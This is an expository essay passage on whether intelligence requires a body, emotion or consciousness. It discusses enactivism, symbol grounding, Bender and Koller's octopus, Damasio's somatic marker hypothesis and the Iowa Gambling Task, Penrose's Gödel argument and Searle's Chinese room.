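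Thompson's standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food for the bacterium because the bacterium has to keep producing itself and can use sugar to do so; nothing in sugar's chemistry alone makes it food. On this view, the bacterium's way of life makes some things around it good for it and others bad, and this is the simplest form of having a point of view. A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low behaves similarly, but enactivists would say that only its designers have a reason to care whether it gets there. The robot does not produce itself, and it can sit unused for a year with a dead battery and then start again. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness.

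Enactivists require a living body rather than the humanlike one Dreyfus asked for, so a bacterium qualifies but no current machine does. Life is clearly not enough for general intelligence, so their claim must be that it is necessary, and the argument for that is weaker. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that other goals in a sufficiently complex digital environment could demand as much intelligence. They add that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could still be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

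An enactivist will answer that such goals belong to whoever gave the instructions. That may be true, but whose goals they are is a separate question from how well the system pursues them. If intelligence means competence, the enactivist has to identify something that a system with nothing at stake cannot learn to do, and the bacterium example does not. Today's models may well lack intelligence if it means caring about the outcome, even if they can prove theorems.

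### The symbol grounding problem

Someone who doesn't think intelligence needs a living body may still hold that a system's symbols need grounding. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) gives the example of a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which leads from words to more words. Similarly, the entry "room 12" in a hotel's booking software refers to a room because the staff read it that way. Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who interpret them.

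*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's symbol grounding problem from the Chinese room, though people often treat the first as a version of the second. In the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Searle meant his argument to apply to every program, including neural networks, whereas Harnad's target was AI that works only with symbols, and he thought the problem had a solution. He proposed that a neural network should learn to sort sensory input into categories, such as horses and striped things, and attach a name to each. The system can then combine the names, so if someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra at first sight. This solution requires senses, but the system doesn't need to feel hunger or keep itself alive.

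Not every word needs its own connection to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network that links each word to the words that define it. A reader who knows a few words can learn any word whose definition uses only those, then use the new words to learn others. The reader can learn the whole dictionary this way if and only if every circle of definitions contains at least one word the reader already knew. The paper suggests that the starting words might be the concrete ones that children learn early, but leaves this to be tested. If a limited set of grounded words is enough, modest contact with the world, through images for example, might ground a large vocabulary.

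### The octopus on the undersea cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's problem to language models. They distinguish form, the marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects forms to something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an utterance means working out i from e. Text contains many examples of e but none of i, so they argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn how the two are related.

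In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Bender and Koller expect the following:

- The octopus can keep up small talk, which only has to hang together.
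- It could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, because it has never seen what the word refers to.
- When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus cannot build one. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well accept this.
- When a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot give useful help. At this point A would notice that something was wrong, if she survived.

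Bender and Koller therefore predict that the octopus will fail when a new request depends on what words refer to in the physical world. When they prompted GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the bear emergency, it generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current models give sensible answers to such requests. Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help the octopus, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A network can also learn general patterns, including from what people write about sticks and bears, and use them to answer a message nobody has sent before. Bender and Koller could say that a useful answer still does not prove understanding, but then the bear example would no longer test understanding. Experiments can test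 how much a model can learn about the physical world from text.

They also cite research finding that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. These findings show that children need more than form to learn a language, but they are weak evidence about machines, which learn to write fluent German from text alone.

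The argument is narrower than its reputation, because it covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller allowed that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, might supply some of the missing connection. They also accepted that a suitably equipped learner could use the tests found in a collection of computer code, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Today's models train on images, human ratings and tasks with checked results, so the argument does not rule out their learning some meaning. It is also not an argument about bodies, since the octopus has a body but no access to what the islanders are talking about.

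### The 2026 proposal: external and internal embodiment

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, lack two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment is interacting with physical or simulated surroundings by perceiving, planning and acting. Internal embodiment is continuously tracking one's own internal state, as when a person registers hunger or tiredness and acts to correct it. The group is led from the University of Southern California (USC) and includes Damasio. Their paper was released as a preprint, and *Neuron* published it on 1 April 2026, according to McNulty (2026) in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*.

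According to Kadambi and colleagues, external embodiment helps models better understand space, what objects are for and how to carry out a sequence of actions. As some evidence for this, they report that a Gemini model that Google DeepMind specialised for robotics completed about twice as many unfamiliar tasks as the ordinary version. They expect internal embodiment to help a model decide what to attend to and remember, and to make it more cooperative. There is much less evidence for this, since nobody had built internal embodiment into a multimodal model when they wrote, but they cite simulations in which simple agents helped each other only when the internal state of one affected the other.

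Their main example of what models lack is an image of about a dozen dots that mark the joints of a human figure. Gemini 2.0 took it for a constellation. Later models recognised the upright figure, but all three that the group tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when it was rotated by 20 degrees. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* attributes human success at this task to a lifetime of bodily experience. But the same article says that newborns, who have hardly any such experience, can also do it, and an inborn ability better explains their success. According to the paper, more training and better designs should improve the models' performance, which would be odd if they failed because they lack a body.

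Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, also made a safety argument. He told UCLA Health that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation. The group proposes adding persistent signals that track properties such as uncertainty and processing load and constrain what the model does. These signals might well be useful, but software could provide them without a body, and training can also penalise overconfidence from outside. An enactivist would add that a number labelled "energy" is not a need, because nothing happens to the program when the number reaches zero unless a programmer decides that something should.

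### Three senses of "requires" applied

These views are easier to compare by what each one says is necessary, in which sense, and what would count against it.

| View | What is necessary | Sense of "requires" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Sensors and motors in the physical world | Practical | A generally intelligent system built without them |
| Grounded cognition | Reuse of sensory and motor systems | None, as a theory of people; constitutive if extended to all minds | Clear cases of concepts that do not depend on those systems |
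| Enactivism | A living body that maintains itself | Constitutive | A machine that is not alive but to which things matter |
| Harnad | A link from symbols to what they are about | Constitutive, for meaning | Symbols that mean something to a system with no such link |
| Bender and Koller | Training on more than form | Developmental | A model trained only on text that can connect words to things |
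| Kadambi and colleagues | Both kinds of embodiment | Mainly practical | A model without them that generalises and cooperates as people do |

Harnad, like Bender and Koller, asks for grounding but does not insist on a living body. The constitutive claims are the hardest to test. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), a post by a Brown University robotics group, calls language models sophisticated "calculators" for words and denies that they are truly intelligent. Since a calculator is highly competent at arithmetic, the post grants that the models are competent but denies them something else, so better performance could not refute its claim.

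The practical claims are easier to test against events. Even Ma and Narayanan, who deny that intelligence needs a body in principle, expected artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. But robots still struggle with stairs, and the most capable systems so far have come from text, images and software tools.

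## Damasio: deciding well depends on feeling

Researchers can't study how a person thinks without a body, but they can study people who have lost much of their emotion to brain damage and whose minds otherwise still work. Antonio Damasio based his argument on such patients, the best known of whom is a man he called Elliot.

### Elliot

Elliot was a competent businessman until he developed a benign brain tumour, which Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* describes as the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed it, but he lost parts of both frontal lobes. The damage was worst on the right and included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio reports that Elliot then went into business with a disreputable partner, against his friends' advice, and lost all his savings. His marriage ended, and so did a second marriage,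 to a woman his family and friends disapproved of. The authorities refused him disability payments until Damasio explained that brain damage had caused his failures.

Elliot's test results did not reveal this. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, attention and language were normal. He easily passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Damasio had expected him to fail. In that test, the examiner changes the sorting rule partway through, and people with frontal damage often stick to the old one. Elliot could also make a sensible guess at the number of giraffes in New York. When asked how he might placate a spouse after breaking their flower pot, he could think of as many ways as anyone else. But after listing the options in one such exercise, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

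Damasio admits that he paid so much attention to Elliot's intellect that he overlooked Elliot's emotions. Elliot described his ruin calmly, and Damasio felt that he was suffering more from the story than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that used to move him no longer did. Damasio summed up Elliot's condition as "to know but not to feel".

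A single injury can damage two separate systems that lie close together, so losing two abilities at once does not show that one depends on the other. Damasio suspected a connection, found the same pattern in other patients, and then proposed a mechanism that would explain how the two losses were linked.

### How a somatic marker works

Suppose a man invests with a charming acquaintance and loses his savings. The loss makes his heart pound and his stomach tighten, and his brain stores a link between this kind of situation and this bodily state. Years later another charming acquaintance offers him a deal. When he pictures himself accepting, the link brings back something like the old bodily state, which marks the imagined outcome as bad. He may reject the deal at once or look harder at its risks. Either way, he has fewer options left to reason about. Damasio called this signal a somatic marker,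 from the Greek word for body. A marker can also be positive and draw a person towards an option.

*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio 1996) proposes that the ventromedial cortex stores only the link between a kind of situation and the bodily state that accompanied it. Other parts of the cortex hold the facts about the situation, and deep brain structures such as the amygdala trigger the bodily response. A patient who has lost the ventromedial cortex can therefore recall that similar deals went badly, but the memory no longer triggers the bodily state.

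Damasio thought that people reasoning without markers have too many possibilities to compare. Someone with ten job offers, each of which could turn out five ways in each of the next three years, has 10 × 5³ = 1,250 futures to compare. If markers rule out eight of the offers, 250 futures remain. In *Descartes' Error* he describes offering a patient with ventromedial damage two possible dates for his next visit. The patient took out his diary and spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he agreed immediately.

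The body does not have to respond every time. In what Damasio called the "body loop", the heart, gut and muscles change and the brain registers the change. In the "as if body loop", the brain areas that map the body take on the same pattern without the body changing. He thought the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's life, but that people may now use the "as if" loop more often. A marker of either kind can influence a decision without the person noticing.

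These allowances make the hypothesis weaker than the claim that people decide well only because they feel. An unnoticed marker is affect without feeling, and an as-if marker does not need the body to respond at the time. At a minimum, the hypothesis requires a learned signal of value that arrives before deliberation ends. Damasio would not count every such signal as a marker, because he thought markers developed from pain, pleasure and the regulation that keeps a body alive. But that restriction concerns the signal's origin, and a signal with another origin might narrow the options equally well.

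An early experiment tested whether the patients had lost the bodily responses. Damasio's group measured skin conductance, which rises when something arouses a person and they sweat slightly. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to loud noises but did not respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did respond to the pictures. So the patients with ventromedial damage could still produce the response, but the meaning of a scene no longer triggered it.

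### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot's case had shown that ordinary tests could miss the problem, so the group designed a game that resembled the decisions he got wrong. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) gave players $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Players turned one card at a time from any deck and tried to make as much money as they could. Every card paid something, and some also carried a penalty. Players did not know the schedule of payments and penalties, or that the game would end after 100 cards.

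| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from A or B loses $25 and a card from C or D gains $25. A player can therefore expect to finish about $25 × (good cards − bad cards) ahead, or $500 for 60 good cards and 40 bad. Nobody could work this out while playing. The researchers asked healthy people with superior memories and IQs to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, but even they could not give the net result for each deck.

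The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, at first favoured A and B, and then moved to C and D. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did the same. A patient known as E.V.R., usually taken to be Elliot, kept returning to the bad decks, A and B, as did six others with similar damage. E.V.R. did no better when retested a month later, the day after that, and six months later, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

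Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were greedy for rewards or indifferent to penalties. In another version of the game, the penalties came first and the rewards came later, and the patients avoided decks that would have paid well later because of the immediate penalties. Neither explanation fits this result, so the group concluded that immediate prospects, good or bad, guided the patients' choices. They called this condition "myopia" for the future.

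The group then looked for the markers themselves by comparing the skin conductance of seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game, in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996). After some experience with the decks, healthy players began to sweat slightly in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients responded normally when they lost money but showed no such response beforehand.

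In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group also asked players at intervals what they knew. Healthy players typically had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. Their anticipatory sweating and preference for the good decks seemed to begin before the hunch. Three of the ten healthy players chose well without ever working out the game, while three of the six patients worked it out but still chose badly. The group concluded that unconscious signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such signals may not be enough to choose well.

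### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they reported. The earlier experimenters had asked them to tell "all you know about what is going on in this game". People often leave things out when answering such an open question, especially things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and asked another 20 to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one.

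With the original questions, students again appeared to choose well before they understood the game. With the detailed questions, nearly every student who was choosing well could say which decks were better and give figures that supported the choice. The students' answers favoured the best decks more reliably than their choices did. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that in the 1997 experiment the preference for good decks before the hunch stage was not statistically significant.

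Maia and McClelland's results show that an unconscious guide isn't needed to explain players' choices in this game, but they do not rule one out. Maia and McClelland acknowledged that players who can report a fact when asked may not have used it when choosing. They also did not measure skin conductance.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, not whether knowledge is unconscious. A healthy player might know all about the decks and still need the signal to act on that knowledge. They cited the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. This is a fair reply, and it makes the argument depend more on the patients than on the healthy players.

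But the patients may have failed for another reason, which is that they struggle to give up a choice that has been rewarded. Decks A and B start well, and the first eight cards from deck B win $800 without a penalty. To succeed, players have to stop choosing these decks. Patients with damage in this region find that kind of change difficult even in very simple tasks where a rewarded picture becomes a penalised one. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients did about as well as healthy people. If they had lacked the markers that anyone needs to choose between uncertain options, they should have failed this version too.

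Bechara and colleagues answered that changing a habit requires a stop signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They added that some patients pass simple tests of changing a habit, and that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, though they return to it sooner than healthy players. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that the ventromedial cortex also has direct connections to the striatum, which helps select actions, so a stop signal need not involve the body or the brain's map of it. The rearranged game shows that the patients' losses in the original game are poor evidence of a general inability to weigh the future, though it does not prove Maia and McClelland right about the pathway.

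### Patients whose bodies respond less

A more direct test is to study people who have an intact ventromedial cortex but receive less information from their bodies. In 2001 Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the gambling task to people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, which cut off much of the sensation from the body below. The injured participants chose as well as uninjured people. In 2004 Hugo Critchley, Raymond Dolan and colleagues reported on patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure and sweating. The patients' bodies produced little of the usual response to emotional events, yet they were not impaired at the task either.

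Defenders reply that the vagus nerve runs from the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, so an injured person still receives some bodily signals. They add that both groups had spent years with ordinary bodies, which could have trained the as-if loop. Both replies are reasonable, but the second narrows Damasio's hypothesis. If a brain can use simulated bodily states after the real ones have faded, good decisions do not depend on current signals from the body. The hypothesis would then claim only that people need a responsive body to learn the markers in the first place, which studies of these patients cannot test.

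### Healthy players and later tests

The gambling task is also less reliable than its fame suggests. In some of the Iowa group's own samples, about a third of healthy people chose as badly as the patients. Helen Steingroever and colleagues found in a 2013 review that healthy players often prefer the decks with rare penalties, including deck B, one of the two bad ones. Someone who avoids frequent losses will take cards from B and D, and the usual score counts the cards from B as mistakes.

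It is also unclear what the sweating means. Skin conductance shows that a person is aroused, but not whether the person expects something good or bad. The bad decks in the original game also had the most variable results, so players may have been responding to risk. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by making the good decks more variable than the bad ones. Players sweated more before choosing the good decks, but still chose them. The Iowa group suggested that the response now reflected a positive marker. That is possible, but it would mean that skin conductance alone cannot guide the player's choice.

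*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined the results for healthy people. Across 15 studies, stronger anticipatory sweating went with better choices (a correlation of 0.22) and accounted for about 5% of the differences in performance. Eight studies that compared the decks directly found slightly more sweating before bad ones (a correlation of 0.10). Two of these had only 12 participants each and reported very large effects, while the largest, with 445 people, found an effect of 0.09. Simonovic and colleagues thought some negative results had probably never been published. In one study they reviewed, players learned to choose well without any measurable anticipatory response.

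A different game produced a similar result. Jarrett (2017), in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test*, describes three experiments by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which players pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned points, but players lost them all if the balloon burst. Players sweated more after a burst, as the hypothesis predicts for a bad outcome. But their sweating before a decision did not predict whether they would pump again or bank their points.

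Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence concluded in a 2006 review that the hypothesis was elegant but still lacked enough support. Later results have not changed that conclusion much. There is good evidence that ventromedial damage harms real-life decisions and blunts emotional responses, but only weak evidence that bodily signals determine decisions in healthy people.

### Emotion as a way to limit search

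Long before Damasio's book, Herbert Simon and others had argued that a mind needs emotion to manage its own thinking, without basing the argument on the body. Simon was the AI pioneer whose predictions Dreyfus attacked. His 1967 paper, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, answered the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected in 1963 that computer programs pursue a single goal, whereas human thinking serves many motives at once and is closely tied to emotion.

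Simon reasoned that a mind with many needs that can attend to only one thing at a time must know when to stop, whether because a result is good enough, time has run out, or repeated attempts have failed. It must also be able to drop what it is doing when something more urgent comes up, as when a man reading beside a river hears a child scream. Simon proposed that emotion causes this interruption. Sudden events, bodily needs such as hunger, and thoughts that bring back an old worry can all trigger it. Experience changes which events interrupt a person and how the person responds.

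On Simon's account, any system with several goals and limited attention needs interruptions if it has to act in an unpredictable world. Software can meet this practical requirement. An ordinary operating system, for example, suspends one program when another needs the processor. Simon's argument therefore supports at most the claim that intelligence needs functional emotion, and people who think interruption is only a small part of emotion will say the argument does not support even that.

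The philosopher Ronald de Sousa was more concerned with what a mind should think about once it has a goal. A person can use logic to check whether a conclusion follows, but endless conclusions follow from what anyone knows, and nearly all are useless. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), he argued that emotions determine what is salient: which objects a person attends to, which questions come up, and which inferences seem worth making. This is an answer to the relevance problem that early AI programs failed to solve. Shakespeare's Othello shows how powerful and dangerous this influence of emotion can be. Once he is jealous, he treats a lost handkerchief as the most important fact and stops looking for innocent explanations.

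De Sousa's answer leaves open how the right emotion arises. Fear helps a walker concentrate on a snake only if it responds to the snake and not to the hundreds of sticks on the path. Something has to recognise the danger first, and that is already a judgement of relevance. Inborn reflexes or learned associations, such as Damasio's stored links, could make this judgement without starting a new regress. But then judging relevance depends largely on learning which situations matter, and the claim that only an emotional creature can learn this needs separate support.

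In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky wrote that the issue was not whether intelligent machines could have emotions but "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". He had a particular account of emotion in mind, though people often quote the line as if it settled the matter. He thought that a mind consists of many simple processes with competing goals, and that emotions help one goal hold off the others. He once kept himself awake to work on a problem by imagining that a rival, whom he called Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. His anger kept him working, even though the real rival had no interest in that kind of problem.

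Minsky suspected that a machine able to alter itself would need similar checks and balances. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described emotional states as different ways to think, each of which switches some of the mind's resources on and others off. If he was right, an intelligent machine might need emotions, but engineers could supply them by organising its processes in the right way, without giving it bodily reactions such as a pounding heart.

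### From human brains to any intelligence

Diaz-Leiva (2026), in *Human Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, argues from Elliot's case and the somatic marker hypothesis that AI has serious limits. He accepts that AI systems outperform people at specific tasks. But he thinks that a system that cannot experience its own fragility can only simulate a preference, and that it will remain "morally weak" unless it has something to protect. Part of his argument concerns consciousness, about which Damasio later developed his own theory. As an argument about intelligence, it goes beyond what the evidence from Damasio's patients supports.

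Ventromedial patients may show that human decisions depend on emotion, but a claim about all intelligence needs a further argument that nothing else could serve the same function. A petrol car stops if its fuel pump is removed, but this doesn't show that every vehicle needs a fuel pump, since electric cars run without one. Damasio's own wording in *Descartes' Error* is usually more careful. He writes that the strategies of human reason "probably" did not develop without biological regulation, and that using them well depends on feelings "to a considerable extent".

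Elliot's case also fits poorly with the constitutive claim about emotion. With very little emotion left, he solved logical problems, learned new material and scored above average on intelligence tests. A defender of the claim can reply that the tests measure only part of intelligence and that running one's own life is the more important part. That view is reasonable, but a defender who takes it concedes that a good deal of competence survives without much emotion.

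Elliot had grown up with normal emotions, so his test scores don't bear on the developmental claim. Patients injured in infancy are better evidence. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities, but their social behaviour was badly impaired and they did poorly at the gambling task. Unlike Elliot, they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. People therefore seem to need this region early in life to learn social and moral knowledge, but not language or arithmetic. The evidence is limited because there were only two patients and the region does more than handle emotion.

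The loss of emotion that ruins business decisions can improve a decision when the odds are known and fear of losing would lead people to turn down good bets. Bechara and colleagues acknowledged that ventromedial patients outperform healthy people at some tasks. In one, reported by Baba Shiv and others in 2005, players repeatedly chose whether to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. The bet was worth $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to take it every time. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet in 84% of rounds, while healthy players bet in 58% and became more cautious after a loss.

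The argument from the size of the search also applies beyond human beings. Any system that has to decide under uncertainty in limited time needs some way to discard most of its options before examining them closely. In people, emotion seems to do part of this filtering. Studies of human brain lesions can't show whether something else could do it in other systems, including the language models that researchers have since tested with the same four decks.

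## The claim that intelligence needs consciousness

Elliot lost much of his emotion but remained conscious, so cases like his cannot show whether intelligence needs consciousness. People under a general anaesthetic stop solving problems, but the drugs disturb much else in the brain besides consciousness. Supporters of the claim have therefore relied on logic, thought experiments and theories about what consciousness does. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer can match human mathematical understanding, which he thinks requires awareness. John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room, accepted that a computer might match people at every task, but denied that it would understand anything. Others argue, more practically, that flexible intelligence needs the functions that consciousness performs in people.

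### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

At a 2018 debate in Milan, published in Penrose, Severino and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (2022), Penrose argued that intelligence, in the usual sense of the word, implies understanding, and that understanding requires some awareness. This is a claim about what words mean. He added that understanding is not a matter of following rules, so no computer program can have it. He based this mainly on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

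Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, a true sentence G(F) that F cannot prove. In Penrose's version, G(F) states that F is consistent.

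The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a machine, and Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematics that people could in principle prove.
2. People can see that F is sound, because it contains only methods they trust.
3. A sound system is consistent, so people can see that G(F) is true.
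4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
5. People can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Any program that outputs mathematical statements corresponds to some formal system, so Penrose concluded that no program captures human mathematical understanding. A programmer could add G(F) to the program as an axiom, but the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains.

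The standard reply is that step 2 assumes people know their own reasoning to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that if people are a sound formal system, Gödel's theorem implies that they cannot prove their own soundness by their own methods, so they would have no way to see that their Gödel sentence is true. Penrose thought that people could check such a system one axiom and one rule at a time. But a simulated brain or a neural network does not divide into axioms and rules that anyone could inspect. An equivalent set of rules exists, but it may be as complicated as the network itself.

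People also cannot consistently assert some true sentences. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while others can see that it is true, but nobody concludes that the others have a mental power that Lucas lacks.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a second argument that does not require inspecting F. A mathematician supposes "I am F". If her reasoning is sound, then so is F, and so is the larger system F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F". She concludes that G(F′) is true. But she used only F and the supposition that she is F, so F′ should also be able to prove G(F′), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Penrose inferred that she is not F, whatever system F may be.

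Chalmers found this argument much better than the first, but traced the contradiction to another premise, that the mathematician knows for certain that she is sound. He used Gödel's method to construct a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". A reasoner who is certain of her own consistency can work out that believing S would lead her into contradiction, so she concludes that she does not believe it. That conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself. Her certainty is enough to produce the contradiction, without any assumption that she is a computer.

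Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner may assert only that particular computations never stop. This restriction allows Gödel sentences but excludes S. The reply shows that a reasoner can trust itself on this limited subject without contradiction, but not that people have the certainty his argument needs. A mathematician can be very confident in her methods because they have worked so far, and still be unable to guarantee that they will never give a false result.

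Mathematicians do make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed the error until 1890. Penrose answered that people can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they could see in principle. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. But one can doubt that human reasoning is perfectly sound without thinking it fundamentally unsound. Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in 1951, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) agrees with him that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine.

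### What the AI proofs of 2026 show

Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no program could capture everything people can establish in principle. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute this argument. The proof is written in Lean, a formal system, so a program that listed all possible Lean proofs in order of length would eventually reach it. Penrose never denied that a computer could produce a particular theorem of this kind, and no finite number of AI proofs can settle his claim.

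But in practice such a list would be hopelessly long. The models succeed because they find promising steps without trying every possibility. Penrose thought people can do this because they consciously understand the ideas behind a proof. He also found it extremely hard to see how AI developers could arrive at an algorithm with the full range of human mathematical understanding, or how natural selection could have done so, since our remote ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. Nobody has shown that a model has that full range, but training on text and on tasks with checkable answers has produced much more mathematical ability than his account would suggest.

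Aaronson (2026) also argues, in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, that current models discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people do. Developers built in no special machinery for self-reference, and the models gained the ability as they learned to talk about everything else. This counts against Penrose's view that self-reference, which is central to Gödel's proof, marked something no program could capture.

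Penrose could respond that the models understand nothing, but that would mean proving a famous conjecture does not take understanding. If he accepted that they understand, he would have to accept either that understanding does not need awareness or that a computer can be aware, and he rejects both. Denying that they understand fits his view best, but it gives up any limit on what computers can achieve. He needs such a limit to support his other conclusion in Milan, that there is no danger of intelligent machines taking over the world, because a competent enough machine could do that without being aware.

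None of this refutes Penrose's theory of consciousness. He thinks consciousness depends on the collapse of quantum states, perhaps in tiny structures inside neurons called microtubules, and that no computer can reproduce this process. In a 2024 conversation, FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he still held that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong about AI but, for all anyone knows, could be right about consciousness. Chalmers doubts that the theory helps explain consciousness, because it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

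### The Chinese room

In the Chinese room, a thought experiment Searle described in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese has a rule book written in English. He looks up the shapes of the characters in each question and copies out the characters the book prescribes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it also handles symbols only by their form. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

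The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics replied that the process he carries out could understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

They also distrust the intuition because the story makes the work sound manageable. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Few people have reliable intuitions about a process of that size, though Searle could reply, perhaps rightly, that speed is irrelevant in principle.

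Searle's Chinese room argument was about understanding, but it also bears on consciousness. Readers agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese partly because they can imagine being him. Searle later argued that a genuine mental state must at least be able to become conscious. If he is right, a system that could never be conscious could not understand anything, however well it performed.

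No test score could refute Searle's argument, because the man in the story already gives perfect answers. A model that gets better at conversation, law or mathematics only comes closer to what the story describes, and the man could write out a proof in Lean by the same method. To refute Searle, someone has to show that a system can understand even though the person carrying out its steps does not. For the same reason that test scores can't refute the argument, it can't be used to predict what a machine will be able to do. It is a claim about what understanding is, and it sets no limit on competence.

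### The functions of consciousness

Psychologists have a more practical reason to connect consciousness with intelligence. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to a light there when an experimenter makes them guess. They rarely use this information unprompted. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised brain processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. The person can then remember it, talk about it and plan with it.

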